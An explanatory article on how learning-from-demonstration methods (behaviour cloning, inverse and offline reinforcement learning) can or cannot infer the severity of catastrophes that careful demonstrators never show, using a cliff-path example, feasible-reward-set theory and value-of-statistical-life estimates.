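# Disasters that demonstrators never show: what a learning system can infer about them, and how it can act without knowing

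## Why careful behaviour says little about disasters

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for training a system on recordings of a skilled person, such as someone driving a car or flying a model helicopter. The system learns to reproduce the behaviour or to work out what the person was trying to achieve. This suits skills that people find easier to show than to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. However, the competence of the *demonstrator*, the person or other expert whose behaviour the system learns from, limits what the system can learn. Good drivers hardly ever crash, so a system trained on recordings of them learns little about how bad a crash would be. The same holds for every *catastrophic state*, meaning a state whose harm is very large or impossible to undo.

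### A walker beside a cliff

Suppose someone walks every day from a hut to a village, twenty minutes along a path beside a cliff. The *state* describes the situation at a given moment in as much detail as the decision requires, which here means how far along the path the walker is, how far from the edge, and whether the ground is wet. The *actions* are the available moves, such as a step forward, towards the edge or away from it. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. This walker's policy is to keep to the side of the path away from the cliff and go forward.

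A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how good it is, and a policy's score is the sum of those numbers over time. If each minute on the path has a reward of −1, the ordinary walk scores −20. The *value* of a state is the total reward to expect from that state onwards, which can differ greatly from the immediate reward. The physics gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. The states, actions, rewards and physics together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty.

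The example still needs a *catastrophic loss*, L, which is how much worse it is to go over the edge than to carry on safely, in the same units as the reward, here minutes of walking. Textbooks on reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine can find a high-scoring policy, often use a cliff like this, and they typically subtract 1 for each step and 100 for a fall. A program that practises on the textbook cliff learns the penalty for falling by falling off many times, but an observer who only watches a careful human never sees it.

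### Copying, explaining, improving

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy π to give high probability to the action recorded in each state (formally, it minimises the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs). This calculation doesn't include reward. A cloned walker keeps away from the edge because the human did, and it has no estimate, accurate or inaccurate, of how bad a fall would be.

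*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from behaviour a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why" the expert acts that way. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then compute a policy from the reward function, even for conditions in which the demonstrator never worked. The method appeals to people worried about disasters because a usable reward function would have to include some penalty for them.

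*Offline reinforcement learning* looks for the best policy it can learn from a fixed dataset, without trying anything new. The demonstrator need not be an expert, but each recorded step must include its reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the theory, recommends this setting when collecting more data is impossible, expensive or dangerous. Collecting data near a cliff edge is dangerous, for example, but if nobody in the dataset fell, the dataset doesn't include the reward for a fall.

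The *support* of a policy is the set of states and actions that it reaches with probability above zero. *Coverage* is how well a dataset samples the states and actions that matter for a decision. A dataset can miss states that are in the support. For example, if a walker strays to within a foot of the edge once in ten thousand walks, that spot is in the support, but a month of recordings will probably miss it.

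Theorists measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. This is usually the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often a pair occurs under the best policy to how often it occurs in the data. If a pair makes up a tenth of the best policy's steps but only a thousandth of the data, its ratio is 100. If a pair occurs under the best policy but never in the data, the ratio is infinite, and improving on the demonstrator is then impossible without further assumptions, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the same theory, notes that even strong assumptions about the form of the value function cannot guarantee efficient learning when coverage is missing.

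How much coverage a learner needs depends on its goal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where the data sample whatever any candidate policy might reach, from single-policy coverage, where they sample what one good policy reaches. Data from a careful walker provide excellent single-policy coverage of careful walking but cover almost nothing else.

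### One record, two cliffs

Suppose the walker never slips, and so can fall only by stepping off the edge, and consider two versions of the cliff. In one, the drop is a couple of metres onto sand and climbing back takes ten minutes, so L = 10. In the other, the fall is fatal and L is a million. Stepping off does not shorten the walk in either version, so the best policy in both is to stay on the path and keep going. The two walkers therefore leave identical records, and an observer who has only the record cannot tell whether a fall would be minor or fatal.

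Recording more walks does not help, because the extra walks are all alike. More generally, *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) points out that states and actions outside the support of the policy that collected the data stay unsampled even with infinitely many samples. A footnote in the paper mentions a reward function that always makes the demonstrator look optimal, which gives 0 for doing what the demonstrator did and −1 for anything else. On the cliff path, this reward fits the recorded walks perfectly, but it gives the same −1 for stepping off the cliff as for stopping to tie a shoelace.

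Real walkers sometimes slip, and they give up time or comfort to stay away from the edge. These sacrifices provide some information about L. The no-slip case deliberately leaves that information out.

The problem is old, though early work on it did not single out disasters. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Kalman asked in 1964 whether observing an optimal controller is enough to recover its cost function, and that Russell pointed out in 1998 that the problem has no unique solution. For example, a constant reward function makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstrator. In 2000, Ng and Russell developed an early method for choosing among the candidate reward functions.

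The concern with danger came later. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) remarks that expert demonstrations alone cannot show the intention to avoid dangerous situations, and proposes observing agents that are still learning instead. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) formulated the problem in terms of catastrophe in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*. They start with a robot that works close to people and must never injure one, in surroundings too complex for anyone to write a reward function that includes such outcomes. They argue that inferring the reward from human demonstrations is perhaps the only workable approach, but that ordinary demonstrations do not distinguish catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones. They illustrate this with a cliff on a grid, and their remedy relies on demonstrators who take visible extra care.

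### The missing action, the missing physics, the missing value

"The data do not cover the edge" can mean several things, and a builder who confuses them will buy the wrong remedy.

A learner may lack the *action* to take when it stands half a metre from the drop, because the walker never stood there and no recorded pair covers the case. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in indoor robots, where expert runs are mostly successes and rarely come close to an obstacle. A single instruction, "step back from the edge", would supply the missing action even if the learner knew nothing about what lies below.

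The learner may instead lack the *physics*, meaning that it doesn't know what happens after a wrong step. Wet turf might give way a metre before the visible edge, or there might be a wide shelf just underneath. Lazzati and colleagues show why this matters even to someone interested only in rewards. Checking whether a reward function is compatible with the demonstrator requires comparing the chosen action with the rejected ones, including the consequences of actions that nobody took.

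Or it may lack the *value*, which is how bad the fall is. A simulator can calculate that a body dropped forty metres reaches the ground at about 28 metres per second, ignoring air resistance, but it can't determine how to weigh that fall against two minutes saved on the way to the village. Somebody has to decide that. This is easy to miss, as the study by Wang and colleagues shows. They added recorded collisions to the training data, which is direct evidence about where robots hit things, but the penalty for a collision is still a constant that the designers chose.

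The value, L, is the hardest of these to learn by watching. Someone can film the edge, survey the rock below it or drop a dummy over, but these measurements don't give L. It depends on what people care about, and careful behaviour gives little evidence of how much they care.

### Harmless gaps and harmful ones

None of this matters for a learner that copies the walker exactly, on the same path, from the same starting point and under the same physics. It reaches only the states that the walker reached, so it collects the same total reward whatever the value of L. Lazzati and colleagues prove a version of this. If the learned policy takes the demonstrator's actions everywhere inside the demonstrator's support, it never leaves that support, so the actions that the inferred reward function favours outside it are irrelevant. A factory arm that repeats one motion behind a fence comes close to this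 ideal, and its builder can leave the penalty for most disasters unspecified.

Exact copying is a strong condition, though, and small errors break it. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) explains that the robot will eventually enter a state that is missing from its training data. A wrong action there may take it further from the data, where its next action is even less reliable, so the errors compound. A cloned walker that drifts slightly towards the edge at each step makes only small errors relative to the training data, but it can still go over. For the same reason, *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs on its own.

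Wang and colleagues measured in simulation how often this goes wrong. They trained a robot by behaviour cloning on successful runs only, all from one environment. It still collided in 5.3% of trials in that environment. In a second environment it collided less, in 3.3% of trials, but ran out of time in 12%, up from 1.3%. In a third it collided in 30.7%. A change of surroundings can therefore lower the collision rate or multiply it nearly sixfold, and nothing in the recordings of successful runs would have indicated which to expect. These figures are evidence about the missing action more than the missing value. A cloned policy assigns no value to a collision, so the figures cannot show what effect a wrong value would have had.

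Consider a learner that plans with an inferred reward function. People usually want such a function because conditions may change. Cao and colleagues stress that predicting how people would act in a new environment requires the specific reward they face, not just one that reproduces their present behaviour. Suppose a storm has opened a ledge that cuts off a bend in the cliff path, saving two minutes but carrying a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall. If a fall is as bad as losing 10 minutes (L = 10), the expected loss is a thousandth of a minute, and the ledge is clearly worth taking. If L is a million, the expected loss is 100 minutes, far more than the two saved. The ledge stops being worthwhile at L = 20,000. Both values of L fit every recorded walk, because the ledge did not exist when the recordings were made, and a planner that happened to settle on the smaller value would take the ledge every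 day.

Whether the recordings cover the best policy well enough depends on how bad a fall would be, which the recordings don't show. If a fall would be fatal, the best policy is the walker's own, and the recordings cover it well. If it would only be a nuisance, the best policy uses the ledge, and the recordings contain no data on that part of it.

### The order of work

Someone building or judging a learner for such a path starts by working out which values the data don't determine, since many of them will never affect a decision. The next step is to work out what people's avoidance reveals. The time and effort they give up to stay safe indicate how bad they consider the danger, but a strong dislike of gambles can lead to the same behaviour as a large loss, so the learner needs to separate the two. Sometimes it is enough to infer what is forbidden, without estimating how bad it would be.

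The learner needs a default for whatever remains unknown. The common one is *pessimism*, which means valuing an option at the low end of what the data allow. Better evidence can then replace the default piece by piece. Driving data can include examples of recovery from a mistake, simulators can produce crashes nobody wants on a real road, a human supervisor's interventions mark the moments that looked dangerous, and people can answer questions about outcomes they have never shown. The builder then has to test whether the resulting caution is enough. A useful question at each stage is how much of the caution came from people and how much the designer added.

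## Working out which values the data leave open

In a simplified version of the cliff path, the demonstrator makes a single choice at a fork. One track leads safely to the village, which is worth 10 (in minutes of walking, as before), and the other goes over the edge, where a fall has value x. The demonstrator always takes the track to the village. If we assume that the demonstrator chooses well, we can conclude only that x is at most 10.

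### The feasible reward set

The *feasible reward set* contains all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. At the fork, it contains every x up to 10. For longer tasks, write Q(s, a) for the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A reward function fits the demonstrator in state s if

Q(s, demonstrator's action) ≥ Q(s, a) for every other action a.

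The definition in use since 2021 required this in every state, including those the demonstrator never enters. Lazzati and colleagues relaxed that requirement in *Offline Inverse RL*. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that the inequalities need to hold only in the states the demonstrator visits. If they hold there, no policy can earn more total reward than the demonstrator's, whichever actions are optimal elsewhere under the reward function.

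Under the older definition, the bottom of the cliff could count as no worse than the path. Suppose the data miss at least one state at every time step. The reward functions that are certain to meet the definition then give each missed state, from the second step on, the same reward as the demonstrator's own action at that step. Nobody knows what the demonstrator would do at the bottom of the cliff, so these reward functions must make every action there optimal. Nobody knows where those actions lead either, so every next state must be worth the same.

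Under the newer definition, the rewards of unvisited states still affect which reward functions fit, because the demonstrator rejected actions that lead to those states. Q for stepping off the edge depends on x, and if x were above 10, the demonstrator should have jumped. The inequalities therefore give x an upper bound but no lower bound. If we start with any reward function that fits and subtract a million from the reward of a state the demonstrator never enters, the demonstrator's total doesn't change, and every other policy's total either stays the same or drops. The demonstrator is still optimal, so the new function fits too. This argument works for a task of any size and for any amount of data.

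Models in which people choose noisily narrow the set of values that fit the data, as the next section explains. But Cao and colleagues show that one number per state is still undetermined, even if the observer has seen every action in every state.

### When nobody knows where the other actions lead

At the fork, the observer knew that the second track went over the edge. Suppose instead that it leads to a fall with some unknown probability q, and otherwise to the village. The inequality becomes 10 ≥ (1 − q)·10 + q·x. If q is above zero, x must again be at most 10. If q is zero, both tracks reach the village, so the choice between them carries no information about falls, and even x = 50 fits. The feasible set therefore depends on whether q is zero, which the recordings don't show.

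Lazzati and colleagues deal with this by defining two sets that a learner can actually recover:

- The *sub-feasible set* contains the reward functions that fit under every version of the physics consistent with the data. These surely fit. At the fork, they are the values of x up to 10.
- The *super-feasible set* contains the reward functions that fit under at least one such version. These may fit. At the fork, they are all values of x.

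The true feasible set lies between the two, and the paper proves that no method can learn tighter bounds from the same data.

No method can learn the true set itself when coverage is partial, even from unlimited recordings. The proof considers two worlds that differ only in the outcome of an action nobody took. Recordings from the two worlds look alike, so an algorithm cannot tell which world it is in. But the true sets differ, so its answer must be wrong in at least one world. This remains true even if someone tells the learner what the demonstrator would do in every state. The proof requires that some policy can reach the missing state, because a gap in the data about an unreachable state does no harm.

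The split between "surely" and "may" leaves out how much the missing physics matters. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) replaces it with a graded measure of how far the demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible total under a given reward function. In the paper's example, the recorded action always leads to a place with reward 0. The untried action leads there too, except that with probability q it leads to a place with reward 1. The demonstrator's shortfall is 0 if q = 0 and 1 if q = 1. Recordings of the first action can't distinguish these two cases, however many there are, so the method reports both a best-case and a worst-case shortfall.

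Real datasets are also finite, so they can miss rare states inside the support. Lazzati and colleagues account for limited data with an algorithm named PIRLO, which removes doubtful reward functions from the inner set and adds them to the outer one. The resulting check classifies any proposed reward function as fitting, not fitting, or undetermined by the data. The first two classifications are correct with high probability. The researchers tried the check on highway driving data.

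A builder should not take a pass as reassurance about disasters. At the fork, x = −5 and x = −1,000,000 both surely fit.

### Paying now for safety later

Suppose a walker spends five minutes on icy mornings strapping spikes to their boots. The natural explanation is that strapping them on has a reward of −5, and the lower risk of a fall later makes it worthwhile. If the only data are recordings of this walker, that explanation cannot be among the reward functions that are certain to fit.

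*Offline Inverse RL* shows (Proposition 8.1) that when the data come only from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given time, any reward function that is certain to make the expert's behaviour optimal must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative, at every step. The data include no icy morning without spikes, so they are consistent with a world in which walking straight on leads to exactly the same situation as strapping on spikes. In that world, the five minutes spent on spikes bring no later benefit. A reward function that is certain to fit must therefore treat strapping them on as no worse in itself than walking straight on.

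Lazzati and colleagues call this a "bitter lesson", because it brings inverse reinforcement learning close to plain copying. It is especially unfortunate for safety, since many precautions are unpleasant or slow and are worth taking only because of what they prevent.

Proposition 8.2 gives a solution when the learner knows where a rejected action leads and its outcome differs from that of the expert's action. Some reward functions that surely fit then give the rejected action a higher immediate reward. In the walker example, it would help to know how often people slip without spikes. A simulator, accident records or a second dataset from less careful walkers could supply this information.

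Knowing the physics makes the −5 explanation available again, but it doesn't by itself say how bad a fall is. At the fork, learning that q is above zero rules out x = 50 and leaves everything from 10 downwards. (What the five minutes reveal about L is a matter for the next section.)

The graded measure is a weaker remedy. Lazzati and colleagues accept reward functions whose worst-case shortfall stays within some tolerance. A tolerance large enough to readmit the spikes explanation also admits reward functions that are wrong by the same amount.

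### Where a decision flips

An unknown value matters only if it could change what the learner does. At the original fork it couldn't, because the village track is the best choice for every x below 10.

Now suppose the learner has to work on another hillside with two paths to the same village. The short path ends in a fall with probability 0.01. The long path is safe but costs 1. Their values are

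- short path: 0.99·10 + 0.01·x = 9.9 + 0.01x
- long path: 10 − 1 = 9

The two paths are equally good when the value of a fall, x, is −90. If x is higher, the learner should take the short path, and if it is lower, the long one. The feasible set from the original fork contains both −89 and −91, with no reason to prefer either, so even flawless recordings of the old choice can't determine which path the learner should take now.

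The catastrophic loss, L, is often easier to work with. Here L = 10 − x, and the choice changes at L = 100. In general, if a risky option saves c and adds a probability p of disaster, it is worth taking only while L is below c/p. This formula gives the threshold of 20,000 for the storm ledge.

### A procedure for finding the open decisions

The same calculation works for a whole task.

1. List the states that the learner could reach in its planned use but that the data never contain. Use the physics of the place where the system will work, not just the place where someone made the recordings. The storm ledge would be missing from a list based on the old path. States with only one or two recorded visits belong on the list too.
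2. Find the range of values that the feasible set allows for each of these states. If the physics is known, the conditions are linear in the rewards, so a standard linear program can find the ends of the range. For a state that no demonstrator entered there will be no lower end. The builder has to pick an extreme value to stand in for it, and should record that this number didn't come from the data.
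3. Vary the values across their ranges and work out the best policy each time. Write down every decision that changes and the value at which it changes.

For the cliff, the result might look like this (the second row is an extra path, steeper than the short one):

| Risky choice | Minutes saved | Added chance of a fall | Worth taking only if L is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stepping off the edge | 0 | certain | 0 |
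| Steep path | 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Short path | 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Storm ledge | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 |

The original recordings show only that L is at least 0, which settles the first row and leaves the other three open. But the builder doesn't need an exact value for L, because convincing evidence that a fall is worse than losing 20,000 minutes, about two weeks, would settle all three. The table also shows how precise further evidence has to be. The builder can ignore an unvisited state whose value never changes a decision, even if the state looks alarming.

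Varying the unknown values together is important because changing them one at a time can miss a combination that reverses the decision. Suppose a path saves 1 minute but carries a 0.01 chance of a fall and a 0.02 chance of a sprained ankle. The builder thinks the fall is as bad as losing between 0 and 70 minutes and the sprain as bad as losing between 0 and 30, and starts with 10 for each. Raising only the fall to 70 gives an expected loss of 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 minutes, and raising only the sprain to 30 gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so the path is still worth taking in either case. Raising both gives 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, which is more than the minute saved, so the path is no longer worth taking.

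The full procedure is practical only for small tasks. A car has far too many states to list, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that in general nobody can learn the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large. They recommend testing one candidate reward function at a time. A builder could set the collision penalty in a driving reward to 100, then 10,000, then 1,000,000, check that each version fits the recordings, and compare the resulting policies. This is less thorough because it finds only differences in policy between the candidates someone thought to test. The paper's guarantees for fixed datasets also cover only tasks with finitely many states, so for a real car the check is a heuristic.

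### Demonstrators who make mistakes

All of this assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, but people usually aren't. Allowing for mistakes by a single demonstrator makes the feasible set larger. If the demonstrator at the original fork may fall short of the best possible total by up to 2, x can be as high as 12.

Several imperfect demonstrators can make the set smaller again. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) declare a limit ε for each demonstrator on how far that person falls short of the best policy. Each limit rules out the reward functions under which the person would have fallen further short. The method keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit, so adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set.

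None of the demonstrators has to be close to optimal, as long as together they cover enough. In a test on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The error was how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the recovered reward function, so 0 would be perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method, which fits one reward function to how often people take each action, hardly improved (0.564 to 0.550). This is good evidence that varied demonstrators can make up for one another's ignorance. However, the knowledge they lacked was about useful routes, and the experiment had no cliff, so it did not test ignorance of disasters.

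A new demonstrator is informative about disasters if she takes risks. Suppose a second walker uses the short path, and the builder declares that she is within half a minute of the best policy. If the long path is in fact better, her shortfall is 9 − (9.9 + 0.01x). Requiring this to be at most 0.5 gives x ≥ −140, so L is at most 150. This is the first limit on how bad a fall can be, and it is enough to show that the storm ledge is worth taking. It doesn't show whether the short path is better than the long one, because the two are equal at x = −90, which is within the allowed range.

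The declared half minute depends on a view of how bad the disaster is, because nobody can say how far a risk-taker falls short without one. If a fall is fatal and L is a million, the second walker's true shortfall is 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 1 = 9,999 minutes. The declaration is then badly wrong, so the method discards the true reward function and the learner takes the ledge every day. Kim and colleagues assume for their guarantees that the declared levels never rule out the true reward. Here the limit on L comes from the builder's opinion at least as much as from the walker's behaviour.

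Rare disasters also require very precise declarations. Kim and colleagues use a scale on which all rewards are at least 0 and add up to 1. On that scale, a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

ε < (share of her time spent on state-action pairs not seen before) / (number of pairs already seen).

Their proof uses a reward function that gives every pair already seen the same value and every other pair 0. If the fall is the only new thing she shows, nothing matters under this reward function except not falling, and her data can rule it out only if ε is small enough. If 200 pairs have already been seen and she spends 1% of her time on new ones, ε must be below 0.00005. If she falls a hundred times less often, ε must be a hundred times smaller.

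Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose values and tightening them gradually while monitoring validation performance. That may work for ordinary skill, but if the validation data contain no falls, a builder can tighten ε past the true value of L without seeing any drop in performance.

They also suggest penalizing reward functions that make unvisited actions look optimal. This would remove the absurd possibility that a fall is worth 9.99 to someone who could have 10. However, that caution comes from the designers, and it applies to a harmless side track that nobody happened to try as well as to the cliff edge.

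## What the price of avoidance reveals

Suppose a walker spends five minutes strapping on spikes to make a fall less likely. That effort puts a lower limit on how bad the walker thinks a fall is, and a precaution the walker skips as too much trouble puts an upper limit on it.

### Lower and upper limits

Suppose a precaution costs c and cuts the chance of a disaster by Δp. It saves an expected loss of Δp × L. Someone who weighs the two correctly takes the precaution only if it saves at least what it costs, and declines it only if it saves no more than that. So

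- a precaution taken implies L ≥ c/Δp
- a precaution declined implies L ≤ c/Δp.

This is the c/p threshold from the previous section used in reverse, since the observer now knows the choice and wants to find L.

Suppose the walker takes a 2-minute detour around wet turf, which cuts the chance of a fall by 1 in 1,000. Then L is at least 2/0.001 = 2,000. On dry mornings the walker leaves the spikes at home. They would take 5 minutes to put on and cut the chance of a fall by only 1 in 10,000, so L is at most 50,000. On icy mornings the walker does wear the spikes, and if they cut the chance by 1 in 500, L is at least 2,500. Together, these three habits put L between 2,500 and 50,000.

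That is enough to reject the steep path and the short path, but not to decide about the storm ledge, where the threshold is 20,000. Another thousand detours around wet turf wouldn't help. The builder needs to see a choice with a ratio close to 20,000, such as whether the walker would spend 2 minutes to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall.

Avoidance that takes no effort reveals almost nothing, because with c = 0 the formula gives only L ≥ 0. An easy precaution against a large risk reveals little more. If someone spends a minute closing a gate to remove a 1 in 10 chance of a fall, this shows only that a fall is worse than losing 10 minutes. Unfortunately, the precautions that everybody takes tend to be like this.

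### A dial for care

In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison built a small world in which caution always requires a sacrifice. They started from the idea that a young animal can learn to fear a predator by watching a parent's reaction, without seeing an attack. Similarly, a person operating a robot slows down when somebody is standing nearby. Hanslope and Aitchison wanted inverse reinforcement learning to use such signals.

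The world is a 4 by 6 grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Entering a cliff square ends the run with a very large negative reward, and reaching the goal ends it with a medium positive one. Each move carries a small penalty and can slip, sending the player in a random direction. To limit slips, the player picks a care level c along with each direction. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), so each extra level halves the chance of a slip, but the penalty for moving rises linearly with c.

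A simplified version with a single move shows why this works. (From here c is the care level, and k is the price of one level.) Let q be the chance that a slip turns into a fall. The expected cost of choosing level c is

k·c + q·L·2^(−c).

Going from level c − 1 to level c costs k and saves q·L·2^(−c). Going on to level c + 1 would cost another k and save half as much. Someone who stops at level c must have found the first step worthwhile and the second one not, which gives

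k·2^c/q ≤ L ≤ k·2^(c+1)/q.

Suppose each level costs 1 and a slip beside the cliff goes in one of four directions at random, so q = 1/4.

| Care level chosen | L is at least | L is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 32 | 64 |
| 6 | 256 | 512 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| 14 (the top level) | 65,536 | no limit |

A single choice determines L to within a factor of two, however large L is, unless the player chooses the top level of the dial. That choice gives only a lower limit on L, because the player could not choose more care.

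Hanslope and Aitchison tested the full version with 14 care levels. They computed the best policy, generated 100 simulated runs from it, and searched for a reward function under which that policy was optimal. The method recovered the severity of the fall. They compared it with an existing method that has no care levels and is guaranteed to find the right reward given unlimited data. After 10,000 simulated runs, the existing method had located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the fall's severity.

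The two setups differ in more than the adjustable level of care. In the baseline, every move goes as intended and the demonstrator chooses noisily, whereas the careful demonstrator chooses optimally but sometimes slips. The careful learner also knows in advance what the demonstrator gives up for each level of care. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from care alone, although the bracket above is a good reason to expect care to help.

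The size of the penalty also depends partly on the designers. Many reward functions fit the runs, and the method picks the one that makes each chosen action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, with no reward larger than 1,000. In the single-move version, this rule always picks a value a third of the way up the bracket (about 341 for level 6). If the player is at the top level, the data put no upper limit on the penalty, so the rule sets it to the cap the designers chose.

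To test the method on human data, one of the two authors played 10 runs of an on-screen version, holding an arrow key down longer to move more carefully. Each run started with a score of 200, and moving carefully reduced it. People don't play perfectly, so instead of requiring optimal play, the researchers penalized reward functions that made the player's usual actions look poor. The inferred rewards varied considerably but captured the severity of the fall. The player was an expert who knew the rules and the purpose of the study, so the result is evidence that the method can work on human input, but weak evidence about people in general. The game also recorded the care level directly, and Hanslope and Aitchison leave inferring it from something like movement speed to future work.

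### Waiting for mistakes

Another way to learn about L is to count mistakes. Many models of human choice assume that people usually take the best action and make bad mistakes less often than mild ones. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is again the action's expected total reward and λ sets how noisy the person's choices are. The frequency of a mistake then determines exactly how much lower its Q is than the best action's. In principle, this identifies L even when avoiding the disaster sacrifices no reward.

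Cao and colleagues give the formula for getting back from choices to rewards. Every reward function that fits has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a|s) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, T gives the probabilities of the next state s′, γ is how much the demonstrator discounts later rewards, and v can be any function of the state. The values of v are the undetermined numbers, one per state, that the previous section mentioned.

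For disasters, the first term is hard to estimate. If nobody in the data ever stepped off the cliff, the estimate of π for that action is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. To get a finite estimate, the observer has to wait for someone to do it. If λ = 1 minute, mistakes become rarer as exp(−gap), with the gap in minutes. A mistake with a gap of 10 minutes occurs about once in 22,000 choices, and one with a gap of 20 minutes about once in 485 million. At one choice a day, the observer would wait about 60 years for the first and 1.3 million years for the second. A fatal fall, with L at a million, would be too rare to observe in practice.

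A run without mistakes gives only a very weak lower limit on the gap. If the observer sees N choices and no mistakes, the gap is probably more than ln(N/3), because 3/N is the standard 95% upper limit on the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. With 10,000 choices the limit is about 8 minutes, and each tenfold increase in data adds only 2.3 minutes. By contrast, one 2-minute detour around wet turf gave a limit of 2,000 minutes. Hanslope and Aitchison suspect that their baseline needed far more samples.

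The model also treats accidents as choices. People who fall off cliffs have mostly tripped, and how often they trip has little to do with how much they mind falling. Suppose one passage in a million ends in a fall and the observer takes this for a noisy choice. The inferred gap is ln(1,000,000), or about 14 minutes, so a planner would treat death as no worse than a short delay.

### The value of a statistical life

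Economists have made this calculation for decades, mostly with wages. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,420 a year for an added 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they accept $14.2 million for one expected death. Dividing the pay by the risk gives the *value of a statistical life*, which is the same c/Δp with c measured in money. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, call this extra pay the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own safety.

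The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it for inflation and growth in real incomes. Analysts use it to judge whether a regulation or an investment saves enough lives to be worth its cost.

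The precautions people decline also show how much they value avoiding a harm. In 1987 the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, estimated that speeds rose by about 2.5 miles per hour and fatality rates by roughly 35% in the states that did so. Ashenfelter told a student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian (*Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life*, 2002), that the totals were 45 million hours saved and 360 lives lost, or 125,000 hours per life. At the average wage, 125,000 hours is worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. Because those states chose to save the time despite the deaths, the figure is an upper limit on the value they put on a life.

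Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the limit is about $3 million in today's dollars. That is less than a quarter of the official value, and growth in real incomes explains only part of the difference. The first figure comes from state governments choosing speed limits, perhaps without expecting so many deaths, while the official value is based on the wages of workers choosing jobs. A learner that took its L from one group would behave very differently from one that took it from the other.

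In *Risk without reward* (2023), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the economist Peter Dorman argues that the studies behind the wage estimates leave out features of employers and industries, such as how much capital a firm has per worker or how close it is to a monopoly, and so attribute those features' effects on pay to risk. A reader commenting on a later post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), finds it hard to deny that risk raises pay when all else is equal, but thinks that a like-for-like comparison of jobs may be close to impossible. The reader also asks how voluntary people's choice of job is. That question applies to demonstrators too, since a driver may speed because the employer sets impossible delivery times rather than because a crash matters little to the driver.

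A separate problem is that researchers are less likely to report estimates that are negative or statistically insignificant. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that correcting for this lowers the average estimate from wage studies by 70–80%. Viscusi, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, also finds significant bias, and much more of it when researchers use only the "best" estimate from each study. But *The Role of Publication Selection Bias in Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* finds that corrected values are higher in studies that use a newer, more accurate count of deaths at work.

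Uncertainty this large tempts people to drop the number altogether. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). The agency argued that its earlier figures had given a "false sense of precision". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes this, and Newsday quotes Viscusi calling a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented". A builder who leaves an uncertain penalty out of a reward function has the same problem, because the planner will give that harm no weight.

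Even a perfect estimate would be a rate for small risks. The worker who accepts $1,420 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not accept $14.2 million for certain death. An L inferred from small risks is therefore safest to use for other small risks of about the same size. (Attitudes to risk, the subject of the next section, are part of the reason.)

### Other reasons for being careful

The limits on L assume that the demonstrator knows c and Δp and cares about nothing else in the choice. Suppose the precaution also brings some side benefit b. A driver who slows down avoids a speeding fine as well as a crash. Seeing the driver slow down then shows only that

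L ≥ (c − b)/Δp.

If the village fines anyone who leaves the marked path, and the walker minds the fine as much as losing 2 minutes, the detour around the wet turf implies only that L ≥ 0, not that L ≥ 2,000. A hidden drawback to a precaution has the opposite effect. Someone who skips a helmet because it looks silly may still care a great deal about head injuries, so the upper limit inferred from the skipped helmet is too low.

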